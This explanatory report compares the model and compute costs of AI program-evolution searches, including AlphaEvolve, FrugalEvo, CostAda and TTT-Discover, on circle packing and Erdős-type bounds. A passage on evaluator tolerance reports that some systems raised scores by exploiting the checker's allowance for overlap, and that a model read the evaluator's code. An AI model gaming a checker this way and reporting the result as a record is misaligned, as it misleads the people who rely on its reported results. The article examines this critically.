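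Model charges for AlphaEvolve's 67 problems would have totaled about $200 at the lower of these two bills, $3 per problem, and about $360,000 at the higher, $5,400 per problem. The cost of a single run is therefore a poor basis for estimating the real total, which could lie almost anywhere in that range, or above it if the team made many runs per problem.

The $5,400 bill also depends on the model and rate chosen. At Google Cloud's list prices, the same tokens would cost about $4,600 with the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, or $2,700 with Gemini 3.5 Flash at the half-price rate for requests that can wait. Waiting would slow the search, however, because each proposal builds on earlier ones.

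### The commercial service

Google began selling access to AlphaEvolve in December 2025, seven months after the white paper. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview that customers could ask to join through their Google Cloud representative. On July 9, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced the release of AlphaEvolve to all Google Cloud customers.

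Google's service supplies the models, the archive of programs and the software that assembles prompts, but the customer has to design and build the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains that the evaluator runs on the customer's own equipment, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer. Customers therefore bear the cost of testing programs on top of what they pay Google to propose them.

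The price of generating a candidate is hard to find. Google's beginner's tutorial states that the only charge is for using the AlphaEvolve service to generate candidates, but gives no amount. InfoQ notes that the release announcement had no price either. Customers reach AlphaEvolve through Gemini Enterprise, and the pricing entry in Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini Enterprise refers buyers to the sales department. eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* describes a newer pay-as-you-go option for Gemini Enterprise, which has no base subscription and charges standard rates for tokens, memory, computing and storage. If that option covers AlphaEvolve, a mathematician could pay for one search without a longer commitment.

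The nearest official figures are the token prices of the two models that the tutorial allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, and the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12. For prompts longer than 200,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises to $4 and $18, which could affect a user who adds several research papers to the prompt. Like OpenAI, Google Cloud bills reasoning as output. It doesn't charge for requests that return an error, but it charges in full for a response whose program fails the evaluator.

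The tutorial's first experiment tests ten programs for packing 26 circles, with a weight of 70% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 30% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its second tests 20 programs for finding a short round trip through 50 cities (the travelling salesman problem). If Google charges only the list price for tokens, the circle experiment would cost about 83 cents with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per program, or about $9 with as many tokens per program as the game-playing run used.

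Ten programs are enough to see the loop working but not to compete with published results. Early programs in the tutorial typically score between 0.8 and 1.0 on the circle problem, while AlphaEvolve's result from May 2025 is about 2.636.

A customer's project can be hundreds of times larger than this. The payments company Klarna tested about 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the training speed of its machine-learning models, according to InfoQ. With the tutorial's mix of models and the same two assumptions about tokens, 6,000 programs would cost between about $500 and $5,600, excluding evaluation. The tutorial's settings let users limit the number of programs in a run, but the number of tokens per program can still change the bill more than tenfold.

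## Packing 26 circles: one problem priced across many systems

Packing 26 circles into a square, the exercise in Google's AlphaEvolve tutorial, is the closest thing to a standard benchmark for comparing what these searches cost. AlphaEvolve beat the human record in May 2025, but Google has not published the cost. Several later systems have beaten AlphaEvolve's score, at reported costs from about $50 down to 55 cents. The newer systems are cheaper partly because they search better, and partly because they use better models and have a known score to aim for.

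### The problem

Each circle has a centre (x, y) and a radius r, so a packing is a list of 78 numbers. A circle stays inside the unit square if x and y both lie between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. The score is the sum of all 26 radii.

Once the centres are fixed, finding the best radii is easy, because every constraint becomes a linear inequality and linear programming solves the problem exactly. Choosing the centres is hard because many arrangements cannot be improved by any small movement, and an ordinary solver that starts near one stops there. Good programs therefore start from a sensible layout and try many variations of it.

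A plain grid of 25 circles of radius 0.1, in five rows of five, scores 2.5, and a small circle in one of the gaps brings the total to about 2.541. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists the earlier human record as 2.634 and AlphaEvolve's score as 2.635863, an improvement of 0.07%. The best later scores are only about 0.005% above AlphaEvolve's. The geometric gains are tiny, but the problem is quick to score and many teams have tried it.

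### Prices and scores

OpenEvolve was an early open-source attempt to match the result. Sharma's slide deck *OpenEvolve* shows how its programs changed. The seed program placed circles in rings around a central one. By generation 100 the program used fixed rows of circles, and after more than 200 iterations it passed the whole problem to SLSQP, a standard solver for optimization with constraints.

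ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, needed far fewer programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a score of 2.635983 from a run of 150 generations. In its announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI promotes the system as orders of magnitude more efficient than its predecessors, but it compares the number of programs, not dollars. With 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per program, as in the hypothetical run priced earlier, 150 programs would cost $13.50 at the standard price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The actual run used a mix of five older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it made extra model calls to retry faulty edits and summarize progress.

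*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives dollar figures for two versions of the same search. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the system passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 400 model calls and $35. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, it took about 900 calls and $6. Each call to the open model cost about a thirteenth as much, but the search needed more than twice as many, so the saving on this problem was less than sixfold, smaller than the order of magnitude the paper describes. Across the paper's nine test problems, the saving in the best runs ranged from about 2.5 to 10 times.

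The cheapest results come from two systems built around a fixed budget. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each run of its system, CostAda, $1 to spend on the open-weight model GLM-5. *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) paired an expensive model with a cheap one from the same developer, first OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, then GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Chen and colleagues also reran OpenEvolve and quote a cost of about $50 for CORAL and SwarmResearch, two systems in which several coding agents work together.

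| System | Year | Model | Proposals | Model cost | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | before AlphaEvolve | none | – | – | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | not published | not published | 2.635863 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2025 | Five Anthropic and OpenAI models | 150 | about $13.50 (estimate above) | 2.635983 |
| CodeEvolve | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | about 400 calls | about $35 | 2.63597 |
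| CodeEvolve | 2025 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | about 900 calls | about $6 | 2.63598 |
| CORAL | 2026 | – | – | about $50 | 2.635985 |
| SwarmResearch | 2026 | – | – | about $50 | 2.635996 |
| OpenEvolve, rerun | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | – | up to $2 | 2.635983 |
| CostAda | 2026 | GLM-5 | up to 100 | about $1 | 2.6360 |
| FrugalEvo | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | – | $1.68 | 2.635996 |
| FrugalEvo | 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Flash | – | $0.55 | 2.635990 |

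FrugalEvo's two prices are what its best run in each setting had spent when it found its best packing. Each setting had three runs, with a budget of $2 per run for the GPT models and $1 for the GLM models, and nobody could have known in advance which run would do best. The GPT runs averaged 2.635989 and hardly differed, so all three beat AlphaEvolve and a success cost at most $2. The GLM runs averaged 2.635422, which is below AlphaEvolve's score, so at least one must have fallen short. Counting the full budget of all three runs, a success with the GLM models cost $1.50 if two runs beat AlphaEvolve and $3 if only one did.

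CostAda's results were less consistent. Its three GLM-5 runs averaged 2.6306, and the spread around that average implies that only one beat even the human record. Based on this small sample, a record-breaking packing cost about $3 rather than $1.

The table also leaves out the cost of running the evaluator. CodeEvolve's $6 run used 10 processor cores for 6.4 hours, which would add about $2.56, or 43%, at the earlier price of $0.04 per core-hour. FrugalEvo and CostAda also count only model charges towards their budgets.

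### How ShinkaEvolve gets by with 150 programs

ShinkaEvolve's first economy is in choosing which program to revise. To avoid both getting stuck on the best program and wasting calls on poor ones, it gives each program in the archive a weight:

Weight = σ(10 × (score − median score)) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of children)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a program's children are the revisions already made from it. Good programs get several chances, but each revision lowers a program's odds of being chosen again. A program that scores 0.2 above the median has a weight of 0.88 before its first revision and 0.44 after it. The search is then slightly more likely to choose an unrevised program exactly at the median, which has a weight of 0.5.

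The second saving comes from rejecting near-duplicates. The system converts each new program's code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with those of earlier programs. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a small language model judges whether the new program differs meaningfully. Rejecting a program doesn't recover the tokens used to write it, but it avoids the evaluation and stops copies from filling the archive and shaping later prompts.

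The third is to learn which model to call. ShinkaEvolve keeps a running estimate of how much each model's edits improve on the programs they started from. It calls the more successful models more often but still occasionally tries the others. The estimate gives extra credit for large improvements, so it favors a model that sometimes makes a large improvement over one that reliably makes small ones.

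Lange and colleagues tested each mechanism on the circle problem. Weighted choice of parents beat both random search and always revising the best program, which started quickly and then stalled. Rejecting near-duplicates also helped a great deal, though nearly all of the benefit came from the embeddings rather than the judging model. The evidence for model choice over calling the models equally often is less clear. Lange and colleagues describe the advantage as significant in the text, but write in the caption to the same results that model choice "slightly improves" performance.

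These tests measure progress per program, and the mechanism for choosing a model doesn't account for price. It gives Claude Sonnet 4 and the far smaller GPT-4.1 nano equal credit for equal improvements.

### Charging each step for what it costs

CostAda corrects this by dividing progress by a factor that grows with the price of the step. In simplified form,

Credit = progress ÷ (1 + w × ln(1 + relative cost))

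where relative cost compares the step with an ordinary model call, and w rises from 0.25 to 1 as the money runs out. Suppose half the budget is gone, so that w is 0.5, and two steps bring the same improvement. An ordinary step has a divisor of 1.35, and one that costs six times as much has a divisor of 1.97. The expensive step earns about a third less credit, which is a mild penalty for six times the price.

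CostAda uses this credit to decide which of its two populations of programs to develop next and how widely to explore within it. Early on, it also rewards improvements to one population that don't improve the overall best packing, since there is still money to build on them. Later, it mainly rewards improvements to the best packing. When the search stalls or spends money for little gain, CostAda can pay for a separate model call that suggests new tactics, but only if enough money remains to try them.

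CostAda's runs averaged 2.6016 on the circle problem after spending 50 cents. Two rival systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, averaged 2.5617 and 2.5717 after spending the full $1 budget on the same model. CostAda therefore needed at most half the budget to reach their scores, though all three averages are well below the human record.

To see which parts of CostAda mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared versions by the quality of the best packing so far, averaged over the whole period of spending and normalized across problems. The complete system scored 0.952. Removing the price of each step from the credit lowered the score to 0.905, and ignoring the remaining budget lowered it to 0.916. The largest drop, to 0.848, came from buying advice without checking whether it was affordable or watching for wasted spending. Each score rests on three runs, and the difference between 0.905 and 0.916 is too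 small to rank those two variants.

### An expensive model for ideas, a cheap one for code

FrugalEvo saves money by dividing the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. The cheap model first improves the seed program alone until it stops making progress, so the expensive model doesn't start from a poor program. The expensive model then receives the problem, the best program and the record of past attempts, and proposes several strategies in a single reply. The cheap model turns each strategy into code and repairs or refines it, with the evaluator's feedback on earlier attempts in its prompt.

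Most of the output in such a search is code, so the price of the model that writes the code matters a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and Luna costs a tenth as much. A 5,000-token reply costs 6 cents from Terra and 0.6 cents from Luna.

FrugalEvo also arranges its prompts to get the discount that providers give for repeated text. The discount applies only to repeated text that runs unbroken from the start of the prompt, so FrugalEvo puts the instructions first, then the programs that seldom change, then the newest feedback. A 20,000-token prompt to Terra normally costs 4 cents. If the first 15,000 tokens match the start of an earlier prompt, they cost 0.3 cents instead of 3, and the whole prompt costs 1.3 cents. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of FrugalEvo's saving comes from this arrangement.

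They did test the other parts, with the GPT models and a budget of $2 per run:

| Version of FrugalEvo | Average of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.635989 | 2.635996 |
| Terra for everything | 2.632278 | 2.635983 |
| Luna for everything | 2.634565 | 2.635983 |
| No early improvement by the cheap model | 2.632417 | 2.635983 |
| No feedback from earlier attempts | 2.633659 | 2.635996 |

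Every version's best run beat AlphaEvolve's result. The complete system's main benefit was avoiding bad runs, which saves money for anyone who would otherwise repeat them. The cheap model alone did better on average than the expensive model alone, probably because $2 buys far more calls to it. With only three runs per version, that ranking could be luck.

Part of the low price comes from the model rather than from FrugalEvo. OpenEvolve, a system from 2025, also reached 2.635983 within $2 once Chen and colleagues gave it GPT-5.6 Terra. The search method mattered more with the cheaper GLM models, where OpenEvolve's best run for $1 scored only 2.598. Wang and colleagues had earlier kept the bill low by sampling a small model heavily. They reached 2.635983 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, generating 512 programs at every step.

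### Choosing which programs to evaluate

EvoAlloc, built on top of ShinkaEvolve, tries to run the evaluator less often. A language model uses each new program, its parent's score and the remaining budget to decide whether to evaluate or discard the program. It follows a written strategy, which it revises as results come in. Without evaluating a discarded program, there is no way to tell whether it would have been good, so EvoAlloc evaluates 30% of its rejects anyway and uses the results to correct the strategy.

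Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared EvoAlloc with ordinary ShinkaEvolve on the circle problem, allowing each 150 evaluations per run. EvoAlloc's average final score was 8.7% higher. In one matched pair of runs, EvoAlloc considered 302 programs and ShinkaEvolve considered 150. On this problem and a mathematical reasoning problem, EvoAlloc needed at least 59% fewer evaluations and 61% fewer tokens to match ShinkaEvolve's final score.

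In the ablations, performance fell when Dai and colleagues fixed the strategy in advance, removed it, or stopped evaluating rejects. The share of rejects they evaluated made little difference to the final score, but evaluating 30% of them reached ShinkaEvolve's level with the fewest tokens.

The last few records on this problem differ by thousandths of a percent, so EvoAlloc could improve on ShinkaEvolve by 8.7% only because ShinkaEvolve scored low in this test. Even if EvoAlloc had scored 2.636 in every run, ShinkaEvolve's average would have been about 2.425, which is worse than the plain grid. The team ran both systems with open-weight models on its own GPUs, without the Anthropic and OpenAI models used in the original ShinkaEvolve run. The test is good evidence that selective evaluation helps a weak search, but it provides little information about the cost of a record.

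The saving in evaluator time is also worth little here. One minute on one core costs less than a tenth of a cent, so 150 evaluations of that length cost about 10 cents. Deciding what to evaluate requires a model call for every proposal, which could easily cost more than the evaluation. The financial case for saving evaluator time is stronger where one evaluation takes hours. EvoAlloc used fewer tokens because it reached the same score sooner, but the token count omits the five ShinkaEvolve runs that supplied examples for the initial strategy.

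### How much overlap the evaluator allows

The scores in the table come from slightly different problems. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, but OpenEvolve's lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to one millionth of the square's side length. Lange and colleagues used the looser check for their main run, and Wang and colleagues used it too.

Adding half a millionth to every radius makes two touching circles overlap by exactly one millionth, which the looser evaluator accepts. Across 26 circles, this raises the score by 0.000013. Under the looser evaluator, the best packings without the added radius score about 2.635983, so adding it gives 2.635996.

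FrugalEvo with the GPT models and SwarmResearch both reached this score. Chen and colleagues took the circle problem from OpenEvolve, and they say FrugalEvo's program finishes by slightly increasing the radii "within the evaluator's tolerance". FrugalEvo's expensive model also reads the evaluator's code at the start of a run, so it could have found the tolerance there. Judging by the arithmetic, the result would probably only match the 2025 packings under a strict evaluator, although Chen and colleagues present it as a new state of the art.

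The lead over AlphaEvolve is about nine times larger than 0.000013, so the allowance does not explain it. Lange and colleagues made their packing pass AlphaEvolve's check by shrinking every radius by one hundred-millionth, and it still scored 2.635983. The looser rule does shorten the search, though. When they ran ShinkaEvolve with the strict check from the start, it needed more programs and reached only 2.635978. It seems sensible to search under the looser rule and then make a small correction, as long as the published score is the corrected one.

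### Why repeating a result costs less than finding it

Every system after AlphaEvolve had a known score to aim for. CodeEvolve's opening prompt includes AlphaEvolve's score to 16 decimal places, a request to beat it, and a list of useful software, including the library that contains SLSQP. Expert hints can change the outcome of a search, as AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets showed. A known score is a hint that a better packing exists, and it also helps the user decide when to stop paying for the search.

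Later models may have been trained on published solutions as well as the score. AlphaEvolve's packing has been public since May 2025, and Lange and colleagues printed ShinkaEvolve's winning program in full that September. Chen and colleagues used models from the summer of 2026, whose training data could include both. A model that has learned the general method, a structured layout followed by SLSQP and many restarts, can skip the stages that OpenEvolve went through in its first 200 iterations.

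There is some evidence against simple copying. CostAda's three runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, another 2026 model, each had a $5 budget and never scored above 2.6280, which is below even the human record. If the model had memorized a record packing, it didn't reproduce it. It is harder to rule out that a model remembered the method, because it could know the method and still need many attempts to make it work. A fairer test would use a similar problem with no published solution, such as the packings of 101 to 114 circles that another team has since tried.

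Changes in token prices also make the systems harder to compare. A model's list price can rise from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.60 per million input tokens for GLM-5, while Chen and colleagues paid $1.15 for GLM-5.3. The Flash version of GLM-5.3, which did most of the coding, cost $0.075. A search that cost $35 in 2025 might cost much less today with the same method, but only if a cheaper model can do the same work.

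AlphaEvolve's team also paid for runs on the many problems where the system set no record. Later teams could choose the circle problem because they already knew AlphaEvolve had succeeded on it.

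## TTT-Discover: training an open model on one problem for about $500

Most systems that compete on circle packing use a fixed model. TTT-Discover, released in January 2026 by a team from Stanford, Nvidia and other institutions, also trains the model on the problem during the search, a method called test-time training. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) report new records on Erdős's minimum overlap problem and one of two autocorrelation inequalities, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They say a run costs around $500, which appears to cover the model but not the processors that test its programs. Other systems have since improved on both records.

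### One step of a run

A run has 50 steps, each with four parts:

1. The software chooses eight earlier solutions from its archive. At the start of the run, the archive contains random ones.
2. The model receives each solution with a description of the problem and writes 64 replies to it, which makes 512 attempts. Each reply contains reasoning and a Python program that builds a new solution or improves the old one.
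3. The evaluator runs the programs and scores the solutions. An invalid solution scores zero, and so does a program that runs out of time.
4. The software updates the model's weights once, using all 512 attempts, and adds the best new solutions to the archive.

The update uses reinforcement learning, which changes a model so that replies like those that scored well become more likely. To save computing, TTT-Discover uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at the rank used here (32) trains two grids of 4,000 by 32, or 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The run takes place on Tinker, a paid service from the company Thinking Machines. Tinker does the training on the company's own computing clusters, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so the user needs no GPUs.

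### Rewarding the best attempt

Reinforcement learning normally trains a model to raise its average score. That suits a model that will answer many questions, but a mathematician looking for a record needs only one excellent attempt. On the minimum overlap problem, the score is proportional to one divided by the bound, so moving from the old record of 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises it by about 0.013%. Replacing one crashed program with an ordinary working one raises the average roughly 8,000 times as much as that improvement does. A model trained on the average can therefore do well by writing safe programs that never set a record.

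TTT-Discover instead maximizes

Objective = log(average of e^(β × score))

The training update weights each attempt in proportion to e^(β × score). With β near zero, all attempts count almost equally, and with a very large β only the best one counts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed value that worked well throughout a run. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one gave almost no extra weight to the tiny improvements that came late. The software therefore sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts, raising it until the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln 2). If one attempt beats 63 others that tie, it gets about 31% of the total weight, or 20 times an equal share. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behavior.

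The rule for choosing starting points also looks at the best result instead of the average:

Priority = best score reached from this solution + range × rank × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)

The first term is the solution's own score if the search has not yet started from it. In the second term, range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the archive, and rank is larger for better solutions. T is the number of starting points used so far, and n is the number of times the search has started from this solution or its descendants. After three such starts, the second term is a quarter of what it would be for an unused solution, which favors less explored ones. The search also never starts from both a solution and one of its descendants in the same step.

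Like FunSearch, TTT-Discover needs a score that measures partial progress, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all score zero. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues) proposes another form of test-time training for problems where an attempt either passes or fails.

### Where the $500 comes from

The estimate assumes an average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens per attempt. With 50 × 512 = 25,600 attempts, $500 works out to about 2 cents each. SkillsMP's *Tinker Training Cost Calculator* lists Tinker's prices on January 5, 2026, which give a similar total:

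| Charge | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 76.8 million | $0.18 | $14 |
| Generating the replies | 409.6 million | $0.44 | $180 |
| Training on both | 486.4 million | $0.52 | $253 |
| Total | | | $447 |

Training accounts for more than half of the cost. Generating the same attempts with a fixed model would cost about $194. The penalty for drifting from the original model also requires that model to read every attempt, which adds about $88 if Tinker charges for this as prompt reading. Depending on that charge, tokens alone would cost between $447 and $535, which leaves no obvious room in the $500 for other expenses.

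Testing the programs could cost nearly as much again, or more. Each program runs on two processors, with a time limit of 10 minutes in the paper's main text and up to 1,100 seconds in its appendix. At the earlier price of $0.04 per core-hour, testing 25,600 programs would cost $341 if they all ran for 10 minutes and $626 if they all took 1,100 seconds. If they averaged one minute, it would cost $34. Many of the programs are themselves search procedures, which tend to use much of the time available.

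The official code for Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues' *TTT-Discover* includes an example command that runs the first autocorrelation problem on four machines with 100 processors each, which suggests how much hardware the team had in mind. These machines can test 200 programs at once, so the 512 programs in each step need three rounds. With a 10-minute limit per program, testing could take up to 25 hours over a whole run. Renting 400 processors for 25 hours would cost $400, plus the cost of any time they sit idle while the model writes. The team's later package is easier to install, but users still have to supply the evaluator and somewhere to run it.

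The same run may cost more today. Tinker planned to raise its prices on July 17, 2026, including a 10% increase for training the smaller model Qwen3-8B, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). The team may have paid less than the list price because it had computing credits from Thinking Machines and from Modal, a cloud company.

### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

In 1955 Paul Erdős asked how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread. The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets, A and B, of n numbers each, so that the most common difference between a number in A and a number in B occurs as few times as possible.

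For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, from 1 − 3 and 2 − 4. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences, so the largest count is 1. When n is large, the smallest possible value of the largest count is close to c × n for some constant c, which nobody knows exactly. There are n² pairs but fewer than 4n possible differences, so some difference must occur more than n/4 times, and c is therefore at least 0.25.

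Examples give upper bounds on c. Researchers describe these examples with step functions rather than listing the sets. A step function divides the range from 1 to 2n into pieces and specifies what share of the numbers in each piece belongs to A. Haugland, in *The minimum overlap problem*, lists the best functions he knows of for different numbers of pieces. One piece gives a bound of 0.5, three give 0.4, and 51 give just under 0.380927, which was the human record. According to *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, a page in an online collection of such bounds, the record was 0.382002 in 1996, and Haugland's 2016 result lowered it by only 0.3%.

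AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924 with a symmetric 95-piece function. TTT-Discover then used an asymmetric 600-piece function to lower it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. The best lower bound at the time was 0.379005, from White (2023), *A new bound for Erdős' minimum overlap problem*, so TTT-Discover closed only about 2.5% of the remaining gap.

### The autocorrelation results and the comparisons

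Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried two inequalities from AlphaEvolve's list. AlphaEvolve's team had used one for the cost experiments, and AlphaEvolve had reached 0.961 on the other.

| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9414 |
| Best earlier AI result | 0.380924 | 1.50314 | 0.9610 |
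| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |

TTT-Discover started from scratch on the first inequality and set a record with a function of 30,000 pieces. Its early programs used gradient-based methods, and later ones used linear programming. The last gains came from focusing on the few constraints that were close to limiting the result. The team did not intervene during the run, whereas AlphaEvolve's team had suggested techniques.

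TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record on the second inequality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, so readers can count the failures. If each of the three problems took one run at about $500, the model charges were about $750 for each of the two records. That excludes the cost of the evaluators and any early runs the team used to choose its settings.

Independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's record on the minimum overlap problem, even without an archive or any training. The tokens cost about $194, assuming its replies were as long as TTT-Discover's. But independent sampling didn't reach the human record on either autocorrelation inequality.

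OpenEvolve's scores are harder to interpret. Tinker limited gpt-oss-120b to 32,768 tokens for the prompt and reply together, and OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many replies broke off unfinished. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn about this and say they left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original system. The scores therefore show that OpenEvolve's default prompts work poorly with this model, but they are weak evidence of how a well-adjusted search with a fixed model would perform.

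### How much the training adds

The fairest test would keep TTT-Discover's archive and its rule for choosing starting points, but leave the model fixed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this test on a different kind of task, writing fast code for a GPU, with the same number of attempts for each version:

| Version | Running time of the best code, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Complete TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
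| Training on the average score | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |
| Training, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Independent attempts | 5,352 |

Training on the average score was hardly better than no training, which supports the choice of objective. Training also did almost nothing unless the model could build on earlier solutions. However, these are single runs on one task, and training makes the same number of attempts more expensive. For the price of one trained run, a fixed model could make about 2.3 times as many. The extra attempts might not have helped much, because scores in the run without training had stopped improving.

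ThetaEvolve, which Wang and colleagues built on OpenEvolve and released shortly before TTT-Discover, provides evidence from mathematics. At each step, it takes 32 programs from its archive and has the model write 16 revisions of each. The archive holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve's standard settings. Replies that contain no edits or repeat an existing program get a negative score, because the model could otherwise score well by copying the best program. The training aims to raise the average score.

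Wang and colleagues compared search with and without training on four problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model. On all four, three trained runs of 65 steps did better on average than three untrained runs of 100 steps. At Tinker's January prices for a model of this size, training on a token costs as much as generating it, so 65 trained steps would cost about as much as 130 untrained ones. The 30 extra steps needed to match that cost would probably not have closed the gap on three of the problems, where the untrained runs had barely improved after step 65. On circle packing, the untrained runs were still improving, and the gap was tiny.

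One training run might also help with several problems. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on circle packing, then used it on other problems without further training. On average, it did better on them than the original model. TTT-Discover's estimate is based on a new training run for each problem.

### ThetaEvolve's smaller budget

ThetaEvolve has no published price. Its 65 steps produce 33,280 programs, with replies of up to 16,384 tokens. If every reply reached that limit, generation and training would cost about $436 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B, plus the cost of the prompts. The evaluator is much less demanding than TTT-Discover's, running at most 16 programs at once for up to 350 seconds each.

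Generating replies in batches also saves GPU time. In a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, ThetaEvolve without training took 5.4 hours to produce 204,800 programs. OpenEvolve, which sends its requests one by one, took 63.6 hours.

A smaller model saves less money than its size suggests. According to Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B*, TTT-Discover's usual model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. With the same token counts, a run with Qwen3-8B would cost about $368 on Tinker instead of $447. Qwen3-8B's results were worse on all three problems, and on the minimum overlap problem it did not even match Haugland's bound.

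ThetaEvolve's record on the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.50313, came from slightly improving AlphaEvolve's published solution. Without that solution, its best result was 1.5068. TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B reached 1.50525 from scratch, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that it made fewer attempts than ThetaEvolve and used a reportedly weaker model. But TTT-Discover also allowed longer replies and gave each program at least 10 minutes to run, so it did not necessarily use less compute.

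### Later records

Both of TTT-Discover's mathematical records were beaten within about five months. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and discuss them. By May 2026, agents there had lowered the minimum overlap bound to 0.380871 and the first autocorrelation bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. They had also raised the second autocorrelation bound to 0.9626, beating the AlphaEvolve record that TTT-Discover had not reached. The agents could download the leading solutions and start from them, which is probably much cheaper than starting from random functions.

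Another system, SimpleTES, then reached 0.380868 on the minimum overlap problem, and *A curated collection of optimization constants* listed that as the best upper bound in late June 2026. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) raised the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912, which closed more of the gap between the bounds than TTT-Discover and its successors had combined.

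## Ten circle-packing records for $27.72

In early September 2026, Packomania, an online database of circle packings that Eckard Specht has run since 1998, added ten new records by Wes Sander. Sander had found them overnight on a consumer PC, with $27.72 of calls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That is $2.77 per record, compared with about $750 per record for TTT-Discover. But the seed program had beaten all ten old records before the first paid model call, and a plain grid of circles comes within 1% of the old record for nine of the ten sizes.

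### One champion, rewritten from scratch

Sander took the problem from the 26-circle benchmark and chose 12 sizes: the well-studied cases of 26 and 32 circles, and ten sizes between 101 and 114.

Discovery Loop is about 400 lines of Python. It keeps a single champion program, with no archive of parent programs. Each iteration makes one model call. The prompt contains the champion's full code, a scoreboard for the 12 sizes, and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. The model returns one new idea and a complete replacement program, which runs for up to two minutes on each size, six sizes at a time. If the new program's total score across the 12 sizes is higher than the champion's, it becomes the champion. The loop also stores the best packing for each size, whichever program found it.

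A complete program takes more output tokens than a list of edits. The 13 replies that contained a program cost $2.13 each on average, nearly 50 times the model cost of a proposal in the hypothetical Sonnet 5.5 run. Sander pays this because a full rewrite lets the model change the whole approach, for example from random starting layouts to regular ones, which is hard with small patches.

A checker that shares no code with the evolving programs recomputes every score. It allows no overlap and shrinks each packing very slightly to remove rounding errors. The records therefore don't depend on the kind of tolerance that inflated some scores on the 26-circle problem.

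Evaluating the programs took about an hour in total, because each of the 15 iterations tested twelve sizes, six at a time, at two minutes per size. Even if the programs kept all 16 of the PC's processor cores busy, renting the same computing at $0.04 per core-hour would cost about 64 cents. Most of the eight hours probably went on waiting for the model.

### Where the money went

The log of the run shows the champion's progress, with the total taken over all 12 sizes:

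| Iteration | Main idea | Cost | Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seed program | $0.00 | 59.39 | – |
| 1 | Shake the best packing and improve it again | $1.19 | 59.49 | New champion |
| 2 | Faster calculation, more kinds of move | $1.05 | 59.66 | New champion |
| 3 | No program in the reply | $0.00 | – | Failed |
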